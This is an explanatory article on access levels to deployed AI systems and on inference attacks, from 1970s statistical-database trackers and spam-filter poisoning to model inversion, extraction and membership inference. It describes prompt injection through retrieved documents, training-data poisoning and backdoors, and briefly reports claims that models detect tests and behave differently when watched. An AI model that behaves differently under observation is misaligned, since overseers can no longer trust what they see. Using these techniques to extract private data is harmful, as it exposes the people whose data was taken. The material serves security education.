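# Levels of access to an AI system: what querying, inference from outputs and influence over behaviour each allow

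## Who can reach a deployed AI system, and by what route

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own servers and sell access to them, and other firms build those models into search tools, help desks and office software. Many people can therefore reach the same model by different routes. Most of them type questions. Some write the software around the model or train it further. Others have no account with any of these companies but write a web page or an email that later becomes part of the model's input.

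An access level is what a party can send to, read from or change in an AI system. It determines which answers the party can get, which protected facts the party can work out from permitted answers (data inference), and how much the party can change what the system does for other people.

### The parts of a deployed system

People often use the word "model" loosely to mean the whole product. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which is an application that combines that network with an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be part of many systems with very different risks.

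In a hypothetical case, a firm of building surveyors pays to use a language model from a large AI company and builds an assistant for its staff. The assistant answers questions using the firm's internal files, which include survey reports, client contracts and a spreadsheet of salaries. It can also send email.

The oldest part of this system is the training data, most of which the AI company gathered from the internet. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its maker. The AI company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, to turn a text predictor into a conversational assistant and discourage harmful answers. The surveyors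 might pay to fine-tune it again on their old reports, so that it writes in the house style. Either way, the weights change, which affects every later conversation with that version of the model.

The firm's system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as to answer from the firm's files, keep answers short and not give legal advice. The firm's software places these instructions before each conversation, and they do not change the model's weights.

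The internal files reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a surveyor asks when a contract expires, the software searches the firm's files for passages that match the question, copies the best matches into the model's input along with the system prompt and the question, and has the model write an answer. The model did not learn the contract in training, and it has the retrieved text only during that exchange.

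Email is a tool, meaning a program that the model can call. The model writes a request in a set format, the firm's software runs the program, and the result is added to the model's input so it can continue. A model that calls tools and acts on the results in a loop is an agent. Its outputs include actions as well as text, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

The model receives all these texts as one stream of tokens, whether a sentence comes from a client's contract or the firm's system prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text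 typed into a web form runs as a database command.

### Five parties and what each can do

| Party | Can send | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider: the AI company | Anything, including instructions that its customers do not see | Weights, training data, the model's hidden reasoning | Weights, training data, safety filters |
| Integrator: the surveyors' IT team | System prompt, retrieved files, staff questions | Outputs, its own logs, records of tool calls | Prompt, file index, tools; weights only where the provider sells fine-tuning |
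| End user: a surveyor | Questions and attachments | Replies, sometimes tool results | Their own conversation |
| Outside author: a client, or anyone with a website | Text that reaches the model through training data or a document | Normally nothing | Part of the model's input, or a sliver of its training data |
| Evaluator: a testing body | Test questions, sometimes fine-tuning data | Anything from outputs alone to the weights | Usually nothing in the product; sometimes a test copy |

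Integrators have wide freedom over what they send to a model but may not see everything it receives or writes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lets developers (its word for integrators) submit any sequence of messages, including "assistant" replies that the model never wrote. But OpenAI may insert its own system messages, which developers may not know about. It also withholds the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, partly because it may contain unaligned content and partly for competitive reasons. End users see only their own messages, the replies and sometimes what passes between the model and its tools. A model behind a developer's application has no way to determine whether there is a separate end user.

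Both OpenAI and Anthropic rank the parties by authority. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the levels allow for a small set of rules that no customer can override and a larger set of defaults that customers can. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's counterpart, Askell and Carlsmith use the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the operators who build on its platform, and users. The interests of third parties in a conversation also count, but third parties are not principals. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but the changes listed there do not affect the ranking.

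Under this ranking, the outside author has no say in what the model does. But companies have to train models to follow the ranking, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Unlike a login page, which rejects a wrong password every time, a model trained to prefer the user's instructions over those in a retrieved email only tends to do so, and somebody has to measure how strong that tendency is.

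One person can also be two of these parties. A surveyor who edits a shared file is an end user when she asks the assistant a question, and an author when the assistant retrieves her file to answer a colleague's question.

Unlike the other groups, evaluators negotiate their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often receive limited access and information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025, had about a week.

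### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Security testers have long classified access by how much of a system they can see, and AI researchers adopted their terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives definitions that later work has largely followed. With black-box access, a person can only design inputs, send them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings. White-box access is full access to the system: the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer), the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result), and the ability to fine-tune. The paper adds a fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, to information about how a company developed and deployed the system.

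The most common kind of grey-box information is token probabilities. Before a model emits each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Ordinary users see only the token that the software then picks. Someone who also sees the probabilities learns much more from each query. If a model would give a certain one-word answer once in ten thousand tries, a black-box tester would need tens of thousands of queries to estimate that rate, while a grey-box tester might get it from a single query. Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities let evaluators estimate performance directly, without relying on repeated sampling. They also note a risk for the provider, which is that the probabilities can disclose details of the model's architecture.

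Researchers define white-, grey- and black-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for those who can also change the training objective. Vassilev and colleagues define the categories by what an attacker knows, so someone who knows the architecture but not the weights is a grey-box attacker whether or not they can query the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, applies "grey-box" to a company that deploys somebody else's model. The surveyors fit that description because they hold the logs, system prompt, file store and tool-call records, but not the weights or training data. They therefore have grey-box access to the system but, by the audit definition, only black-box access to the model inside it, unless the provider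 returns probabilities.

Black-box access can also give some users more privileges than others. The black-box options that Charnock and colleagues list for evaluators include a version of the model without its training against harmful answers, the raw chain of thought, and a switch to turn off the safety filters. Evaluators with these options are still only asking questions and looking at outputs, but an ordinary customer gets none of them.

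How much the difference matters for testing is still disputed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are losing their value because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour. Apollo's business includes such evaluations, so it would benefit from fuller access, but the worry does not depend on who raises it. If models behave differently when observed, observing more of their behaviour will not fix the problem. Providers, however, fear that fuller access could lead to theft. Charnock and colleagues think that providers can contain this risk, for instance by letting evaluators run white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

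### What an attacker can control

Colour labels such as "black-box" and "white-box" describe what a party can see. NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, also classifies attacks by what a party can control, an approach that dates back to research on spam filters. It lists these kinds of control separately for predictive AI, meaning models that sort inputs into categories or forecast a number, and generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content.

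| Capability | What the attacker can do | NIST list |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training examples | Both |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Both |
| Query access | Send inputs and receive outputs | Both |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that a finished model has to judge | Predictive |
| Label limit | Marks whether the attacker controls the labels on training examples | Predictive |
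| Source code control | Modify the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | Predictive |
| Resource control | Modify documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time | Generative |

The predictive list has six entries. One of them, label limit, is a restriction rather than a power. A label is the right answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" or "not spam", and some attacks work even when the attacker can plant examples but can't choose their labels. The generative list has four entries. It leaves out labels, testing data and source code, although Vassilev and colleagues still treat the software supply chain as a risk under a separate heading. It adds resource control, which is the closest equivalent to testing data control. An attacker who wants to fool a spam filter writes the message it classifies, whereas a language model's input is compiled from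 several sources, and an attacker may need to supply only one of them.

Attackers use these capabilities to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, the classic properties of a secure system. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it, and a trainee who gets the salary figures out of the surveyors' assistant violates it. Integrity means that the system does what its owners intend, and a client whose contract contains a hidden line that makes the assistant misstate the terms violates it. Availability means that people who rely on the system can use it when they need it, and somebody who ties it up with enormous requests violates it. NIST calls attacks on confidentiality "privacy" attacks, as is usual in this field. For generative AI, it adds another aim, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions on what a model will produce.

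### Why access is not a single ladder

The provider is the most powerful of the five parties, but the other four, including the anonymous public, cannot all be ranked in order of power. In terms of NIST's capabilities, a surveyor who pays to use the assistant has only query access. An outside author cannot query the assistant but may have resource control, through a contract that the assistant retrieves, and some training data control, through a web page that the provider collects. Neither party has all of the other's capabilities, so neither ranks above the other.

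Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, raise a related objection to the graded release levels that researchers proposed in 2023. They argue that the idea of a "spectrum of access" improved on a simple choice between open and closed, but risks implying that usefulness rises steadily with access, and in the same way in every domain. They describe access by specifying which group may do what (sample, inspect, fine-tune or modify) with which part of a model. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support, make finer distinctions. They separate seven kinds of access, including reading a model's internals, writing to them, setting its configuration, and reaching the tools and networks around it. Extra access of one kind does not reliably make up for a lack of another. Charnock and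 colleagues give the example of backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, which are very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

Kembery and colleagues point out that users may be able to extract information about one component of an AI system through their access to another. For example, if a provider withholds the training data but lets users query the system, their queries may still reveal some information about that data.

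### What a file permission leaves open

Offices already use permissions to control access. A surveying firm's file server keeps a list of who may open the salary spreadsheet and checks it every time someone tries. The mail server controls which accounts may send email. These permissions apply to an object or a command, and the same request gets the same result.

An assistant's answer is a new text that the model composes on the spot, with no permissions attached. If the assistant searches files with an account that can open everything, a trainee's question may bring salary rows into the model's input. The file server will not detect a problem, because the account was entitled to open the spreadsheet. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* that a language model has no built-in notion of who is asking. They write that permissions used to determine which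 data a system could return, and that for generative systems they must also constrain what the system can infer or produce.

Their experiment shows how much easier the problem is when the output has a fixed form. They had models turn questions into database queries under role-based rules. A query *y* complies for a user *u* if every table it uses is on the user's list, tab(*y*) ⊆ *T*ᵤ, and the same holds for every column. A short program can check this without error because a query names its tables. The models were much less reliable at judging compliance. On BIRD, a set of enterprise-scale databases, four models without worked examples scored between 0.55 and 0.76 on refusals, where 1 is perfect, when they had to decide on permission and write the query in a single step. They scored between 0.82 and 0.85 when a second model call checked the query against the rules. These were small models,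 far weaker than the best of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But the surveyors' assistant answers in prose, which does not list the tables it drew on, so a short program cannot check its answers in the same way.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same gap. Conventional access control determines whether information reaches the model, but largely does not control how the model then uses it. The paper's method adjusts the model's internal activations according to the user's permission level. In tests on a medical dataset, it reduced the share of answers that disclosed restricted information to between 0 and 2.5 per cent. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which the surveyors do not have because they are customers of a closed model.

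Permission to send email has the same weakness. The mail server can check that the assistant is allowed to send messages, but it can't determine whether the instruction to send a particular message came from the surveyor at the keyboard or from a line in a client's document.

Closing the salary spreadsheet to the assistant would not settle the matter either. If a project budget that every surveyor may open lists a manager's hours and what the firm paid her for them, the assistant can divide pay by hours and report her hourly rate. It can do this without anyone opening the salary spreadsheet or bypassing its permissions.

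## Databases and spam filters: the problem before language models, 1970s to 2010

The surveyors' payroll problem is much older than language models. In the 1970s, census offices, hospitals and large employers held records that outsiders wanted to study. Many used a statistical database, which answers questions about groups (totals, averages, counts) but does not show any one person's record. A user who asks enough of these questions may still find out what a particular person earns.

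In a textbook case, two averages reveal what one person earns. Five people in an office earn 60,000 on average. One of them leaves, and the remaining four earn 55,000 on average. The totals are 300,000 and 220,000, so the person who left earned 80,000. Neither average names anybody, and a user entitled to see both has broken no rule. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) concluded that access controls were the wrong tool for this problem, because even sophisticated ones took no account of the answers a user had already received. In *Data Security*, a survey from the same year, Denning and Denning treated "inference controls" as a separate safeguard from access controls, which regulate who may read or write a set of data, and from flow controls, which regulate where the information may go next.

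### Small groups and trackers

An obvious inference control is to refuse questions about small groups. Suppose a database holds records on *n* people and answers questions only about groups of at least *k*. It must also refuse questions about groups larger than *n* − *k*. Otherwise, a user could ask for the total for everyone, then the total for everyone except one person, and subtract to get that person's figure. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that even with both limits in place, a user can almost always work out the figures the limits are meant to protect.

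In one example, a fictional college has a database of twelve people and *k* = 2. A user asks for the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science, and the system refuses because a group of one is smaller than *k*. The user then asks for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and the total for all women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. Both groups are large enough for the system to answer, and the difference between the totals, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

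A tracker is the description of a permitted group that makes this subtraction possible. Jan Schlörer, a researcher at the University of Ulm, had already described trackers that work against one individual and depend on knowing something about that person. Denning and colleagues added the general tracker, which works against everyone in the database. It is any group *T* with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members. If *q* is a total and *C* is a group too small to ask about, then

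*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

Each person outside *C* falls into exactly one of the two groups on the right, and each member of *C* falls into both. Subtracting the total for everyone therefore leaves the total for *C*. With "men" as the tracker, Dodd's salary is 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000. A questioner can find any forbidden figure with at most six questions.

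Raising *k* does not help much. A general tracker exists whenever *n* is at least 4*k* and the database contains at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable kinds of people. Using a pair of trackers together extends the method to *k* = *n*/3, at which point the system refuses too many questions to be of much use for research. Trackers also seem easy to find. Schlörer calculated that often more than 99 per cent of possible groups would work, though he assumed that every value in a category is equally common, and Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. They also noted that greater variety among the people in a database makes it both more useful for statistics and more likely to have a tracker.

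They concluded that no system can keep its records completely secret and also give exact statistics for any group a user defines. A designer has to relax one of the two requirements.

### How inexact the answers must be

Most later work dropped the requirement that answers be exact. If the system adds a random error to each answer, subtracting one answer from another no longer gives an exact result. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be to protect privacy. In their model, each of *n* people has one secret bit, 1 or 0, which might record whether the person has a certain disease. A user may pick any set of people and ask how many have a 1, and the system returns an approximate count.

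Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), summarise the result. If the system does not restrict the questions, the errors must be at least on the order of √*n*. With smaller errors, an attacker with realistic computing power can rebuild the database almost exactly, getting perhaps 0.01 per cent of the entries wrong. For 10,000 people √*n* is 100, so a system whose counts are always right to within a few people is vulnerable. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, the errors must grow in proportion to *n*, which would make the answers worthless.

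Roughly speaking, each approximate count rules out every version of the database that would have produced a clearly different count. After enough counts, the only versions left agree with the real one nearly everywhere. Many answers together can therefore expose the database, even if each one is vague and harmless on its own.

The theorem applies to systems that answer very many questions about arbitrary groups, so it doesn't mean that every published table is unsafe. Dwork and Nissim concluded in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004) that the total number of questions must grow more slowly than the number of people in the database, *n*, because otherwise the noise needed to protect privacy makes the database almost useless. Under such a limit, errors smaller than √*n* are enough to protect privacy, and these are smaller than the sampling error a statistician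 would expect anyway.

### Differential privacy

The 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues also gave the field a definition of what a system should guarantee. They called it ε-indistinguishability, and it soon became known as differential privacy. In the form that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) use in a revised version of the paper, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

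for every pair of neighbouring databases *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs. Neighbouring databases are identical except that one of them contains one additional person's record. *M* is the procedure that turns a database into an answer, and it must involve some randomness. Pr is the probability over *M*'s own random choices, so the definition makes no assumption about the data or about what an attacker already knows. The number ε (epsilon) limits the privacy loss. Since *x* and *x*′ can swap places, the inequality holds in both directions, and no output can be much likelier with a person's record than without it.

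If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.11, so one person's presence can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 per cent. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and if ε is 5, it is about 148, which is hardly a guarantee. If ε is 0, the output cannot depend on the data.

Dwork and colleagues also showed how to meet the definition. The designer works out the sensitivity of the question, which is the largest change that one record could make to the true answer. The system then adds noise whose typical size is the sensitivity divided by ε. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. A head count has a sensitivity of 1, because one person changes it by at most 1.

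Salaries are harder. If nobody in the five-person office can earn more than 200,000, one record could change the payroll total by up to that amount, so with ε = 1 the typical noise is 200,000 on a true total of 300,000. That hides the leaver's 80,000 but also makes the average useless. In a company of 100,000 people, the same noise would shift the average salary by about 2. Differential privacy works well for large populations but badly for small offices, which fits its purpose of revealing facts about groups while concealing facts about individuals.

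Losses also add up across answers. Two answers with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2, and a hundred with ε = 0.1 each have one of at most 10. Dwork and colleagues compare ε to a budget that successive questions use up. The system therefore has a record of how much it has already disclosed, and Dobkin, Jones and Lipton had found that access controls lacked such a record. The US Census Bureau ran the first large public implementation of a variant of the definition in the mapping tool OnTheMap, and developers have since applied the definition to training language models.

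The guarantee is narrower than the word "privacy" suggests. In an example from the 2017 version, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. If a differentially private study finds that smoking goes with lung disease, the attacker will conclude that she is at high risk. This is not a breach under the definition, because the attacker would have concluded the same if Alice had stayed out of the study. The guarantee also limits only the effect of one record at a time, so it does not protect a secret that many records share, such as a firm's total wage bill or a rumour that appears in forty employees' files. Whoever holds the original database can still read it or have it stolen. The definition does not set ε, which Dwork and colleagues leave to policy, so an organisation can truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε so large that it protects very little.

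### Labels for secrecy and for integrity

Dwork pointed out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that this privacy problem would remain even if an organisation perfectly controlled who gets information, where it flows and what people use it for. Military computing in the 1970s concentrated on information flow. In a survey of formal security models, Landwehr (1981) observed that designers first have to decide what "secure" means for their own needs. It mostly meant secrecy for armed forces that wanted people with different clearances to share one computer.

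The best-known model began with Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a report for MITRE, an American research organisation. The Bell-LaPadula model gives every file, user and running program a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. A program may read only files at its own level or below, and write only to files at its own level or above. The reading rule is ordinary clearance. The writing rule stops a program that has read a secret file from copying the contents into an unclassified one, whether deliberately or by accident. A list of permitted readers cannot prevent this, because anyone who may read a file can usually copy it. The writing rule also gets in the way of ordinary work, since a user logged in at top secret cannot send an unclassified note.

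Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity. In his model the levels rank trustworthiness, and a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy. For example, a payroll program could not take figures from a file that any visitor can edit, and a visitor's program could not alter the payroll. If an organisation applied both models with the same set of levels, every program could read and write only at its own level. Real systems therefore need separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness, and some trusted programs that may break the rules.

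Neither model solves the aggregation problem, in which permitted facts add up to a secret one. A navy might reasonably leave a fuel order, a cancelled leave roster and a harbour booking unclassified, but someone who reads all three can work out a secret sailing date. Reading each document obeys the Bell-LaPadula rules, because the labels apply to single documents. The navy could give the combination a higher label than its parts, but it would have to anticipate the combination and track who had read what. For much of the twentieth century, documents were partly protected by the work needed to find and compare them. That protection shrinks when an office assistant can search every file in seconds.

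### The confused deputy

Permissions can also fail when one program works for two parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer typed the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

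The compiler, acting as the customer's deputy, used its own authority to do something that the customer's authority did not cover, so the customer did not need to break into anything. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

Simple patches did not work. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy recalled that the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

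Hardy recommended capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer who wants debugging output has to give the compiler a capability for the destination, so a customer without one for the billing file cannot send the output there. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this principle, and his evidence was one anecdote and his experience as a designer, but his diagnosis has lasted. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition, in a programming-language setting, of a program free from confused deputy attacks, and related it to the flow of untrusted information, which was Biba's subject.

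The surveyors' assistant, which can send the firm's email and also reads clients' documents, is in much the same position as the compiler.

### Spam filters and the mail they learn from

A spam filter, unlike Tymshare's compiler, learns from the mail it receives, so every sender has a little influence over it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on such learning systems, and its "influence" axis separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. A causative attack alters what the system learns by way of its training data, as when a spammer sends messages so that the filter will learn the wrong lesson from them. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and probes the finished system for information or mistakes, as when a spammer disguises a suspicious word to get one message through.

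*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the scheme and applied it to spam. The scheme's other two axes describe the attacker's aim. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the filter, and an availability attack makes the filter block legitimate ones. Either can target a particular message or a broad class of messages.

Sending an email can give a person both kinds of influence, and anybody can send one. A company that retrains its filter every week on everything that arrives lets anyone add to its training data, though it probably doesn't think of this as a permission.

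The group tested the idea on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, combines the scores, and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumed an attacker who could write the body of an email but not choose its label, so the filter always trained on the attacker's messages as spam. The messages contained large numbers of ordinary words, which the filter learned to associate with spam. The more effective of two practical versions of the attack made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail when 101 such messages were added to a training set of 10,000.

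The attack messages were much longer than ordinary mail, however, so one per cent of the messages made up far more than one per cent of the text. At two per cent, the attack messages contained over six times as many words and symbols as all the original mail. A filter that limited the length of its training messages would have been harder to attack.

The 2010 paper reports a separate experiment with training sets of about 1,000 messages, of which one per cent were hostile. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

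| Hostile messages in the training set | Labelled legitimate | Unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Words from an English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Words common in online newsgroups | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (a theoretical limit) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

Barreno and colleagues also tested a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the results clearly worse. It caught all of these broad attacks and brought the share of legitimate mail correctly labelled back to 95 per cent. However, their unoptimised version made training about a hundred times slower, and it rejected about 3 per cent of harmless messages.

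The defence was much weaker against an attack on one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Even when the attacker had guessed every word of the target, the defence removed only a quarter of the hostile messages, and the filter labelled 66 per cent of the targets as spam, compared with 86 per cent without the defence. It did poorly because its test measures damage to mail the defender already has, and the target has not yet arrived. The percentages are rough because the experiment covered only 35 targets, but this explanation does not depend on them.

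Barreno and colleagues (2010) also suggested, without testing the idea, that the way a trained filter treats certain words might reveal something about the contents or senders of the mail it learned from. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy violations to the classification, to cover attackers who use a learning system's responses to work out confidential facts about its training data.

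## What queries reveal about a model and its training records, 2015 to 2024

The worry that a trained model might reveal its training data soon applied to much more than spam filters. By 2015 a company could upload a table of customer records to Google, Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller firm called BigML and have a model trained on it. The company could then query the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Some services also let a model's owner sell its predictions to strangers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google's minimum price for such predictions was 50 cents per thousand queries.

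Most of these models were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A bank's model might label a loan applicant "likely to repay". Nearly every service also returned a confidence score, the probability the model assigned to that label. Buyers paid for predictions, while the model and its training records were supposed to stay secret. Researchers of the time called this black-box access even when it included the scores. Later writers usually class token probabilities, the equivalent for language models, as grey-box information.

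### Why answers carry information

A model calculates each prediction from its parameters, the numbers set in training, so each answer limits what those numbers can be. Suppose a surveyor's model values a flat at a fixed sum plus a rate per square metre. It values a flat of 100 square metres at 230,000 and one of 110 square metres at 250,000. A customer who has paid for both valuations can work out that the rate is 2,000 and the fixed sum is 30,000, and now has a copy of the model.

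If the model returned only whether a flat was worth more than 240,000, each answer would rule out some combinations of rate and fixed sum and leave many others possible. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. Amazon's confidence scores had sixteen significant digits in 2016, which can encode about fifty bits.

A model's answers carry information about its training records because training reduces its errors on those records, so it tends to be more confident about them than about similar records it has never processed. When the difference is large, the model is overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its training records that don't hold for other data. The labels alone may not show this difference, because the model can classify both a familiar and an unfamiliar record correctly, but its confidence scores might be 99.9 per cent for the familiar record and 80 per cent for the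 unfamiliar one.

### Survey answers and faces

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used such scores for model inversion, working backwards from a model's outputs to facts about its inputs. Two of their targets were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of branching questions. BigML's users had built these trees from surveys and published them. One survey asked Americans how they liked their steak and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The attacker knew most of a person's other answers and tried to infer the one about cheating.

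With black-box access and four queries per person, 86 per cent of the people the attack identified as cheats had admitted cheating. The figure was 100 per cent with white-box access, which on BigML included the number of training respondents at each branch. Both versions found only about a fifth of those who had admitted cheating, roughly 12 of 57.

The other survey asked 16,127 people whether they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. The black-box attack was wrong about most of the people it picked out. The white-box attack was again never wrong, but it found only 0.7 per cent of the people who had answered yes, or about twenty. Guessing "no" for every respondent would have been slightly more accurate overall than the white-box attack, without exposing anyone. Both attacks were much less precise for people whose answers were not in the training data.

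Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked face-recognition models trained on photographs of 40 people. They produced an image of a person's face from the name alone. Paid participants who saw an image reconstructed from the simplest model picked the right person out of five photographs up to 87 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues reported that the black-box version of the attack needed about 20,600 queries per face. Images from two more complex networks were blurrier, and Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that a single black-box attempt on either one would take 50 to 80 days.

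An image of this kind shows what a model associates with a category, not a copy of a training photograph. The image resembled a real person because each category held seven photographs of one individual. A category such as "cat" would have given a blend of many cats. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) noted that inversion had so far worked only on simple models, and reported a method with high success rates against deep networks.

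### Copying a model for a few cents

In model extraction, an attacker recovers a model's parameters, or a working copy of the model, from its outputs. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, to avoid attacking anyone else's, and then tried to copy them through the ordinary API.

Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying one that predicted income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Copying a credit-risk tree at BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. Each copy agreed with the original on every input tested. A customer who expected to need more than 1,150 credit predictions would have saved money by copying the model.

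So few queries were enough because the models were small and the scores precise. Logistic regression, the type of model Amazon offered, computes a probability *p* from *d* input values **x** by the rule

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w** · **x** + *β*,

where the *d* weights **w** and the constant *β* are the secret. An exact score turns this into one linear equation, and *d* + 1 independent equations determine *d* + 1 unknowns. The owner may have trained the model on a thousand records or a billion, and the copy costs the same. On the two-category models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, extraction took 41 queries on average.

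They then removed the scores. With labels alone, copying the same models took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many. The factor was about a hundred for models with more than two categories. Hiding the scores did not prevent copying, and 2,050 queries cost only about a dollar on Google's service at the time. But the neural networks in the study were tiny. One had 2,225 parameters, and a close copy took 11,125 queries even with full scores. At five queries per parameter, copying a model with billions of parameters would be impractical, and large language models also have features that these methods could not handle.

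Extraction can also change an attacker's level of access. Tramèr and colleagues copied the simplest of the 2015 face models with 41,216 queries and ran the white-box inversion on their copy. They recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries that black-box inversion would have needed.

### Was this record in the training data?

A person's presence in a dataset can itself be a secret. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a woman's record was in the training data learns that she has the disease. Shokri and colleagues asked whether an outsider could find out that a record was used in training in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016, presented in 2017). In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and uses the model's behaviour to decide whether the model was trained on it.

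Their question about membership avoids a difficulty with inversion, which is that any useful model reveals something about people who never gave their data, as in the example of Alice the smoker. Membership concerns only the people whose records the owner used to train the model.

Shokri and colleagues mainly targeted models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shoppers' purchase histories to sort customers into 100 shopping styles. The attacker had black-box access with confidence scores. The researchers trained their own models on similar data, so they knew which records each had been trained on, and used these models to learn how scores differ between training records and other records. After this preparation, some versions of the attack needed only one query to the target per record.

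For the typical shopping style, 94 per cent of the records that the attack identified as part of the Google model's training data were in it. The figure was 74 per cent for Amazon's default settings, and random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. In both cases the attack found almost every training record. For half of the medical procedures covered by a Google model trained on hospital stays in Texas, more than 70 per cent of the identifications were correct. The Google models leaked the most, and Google gave its customers no settings for reducing overfitting.

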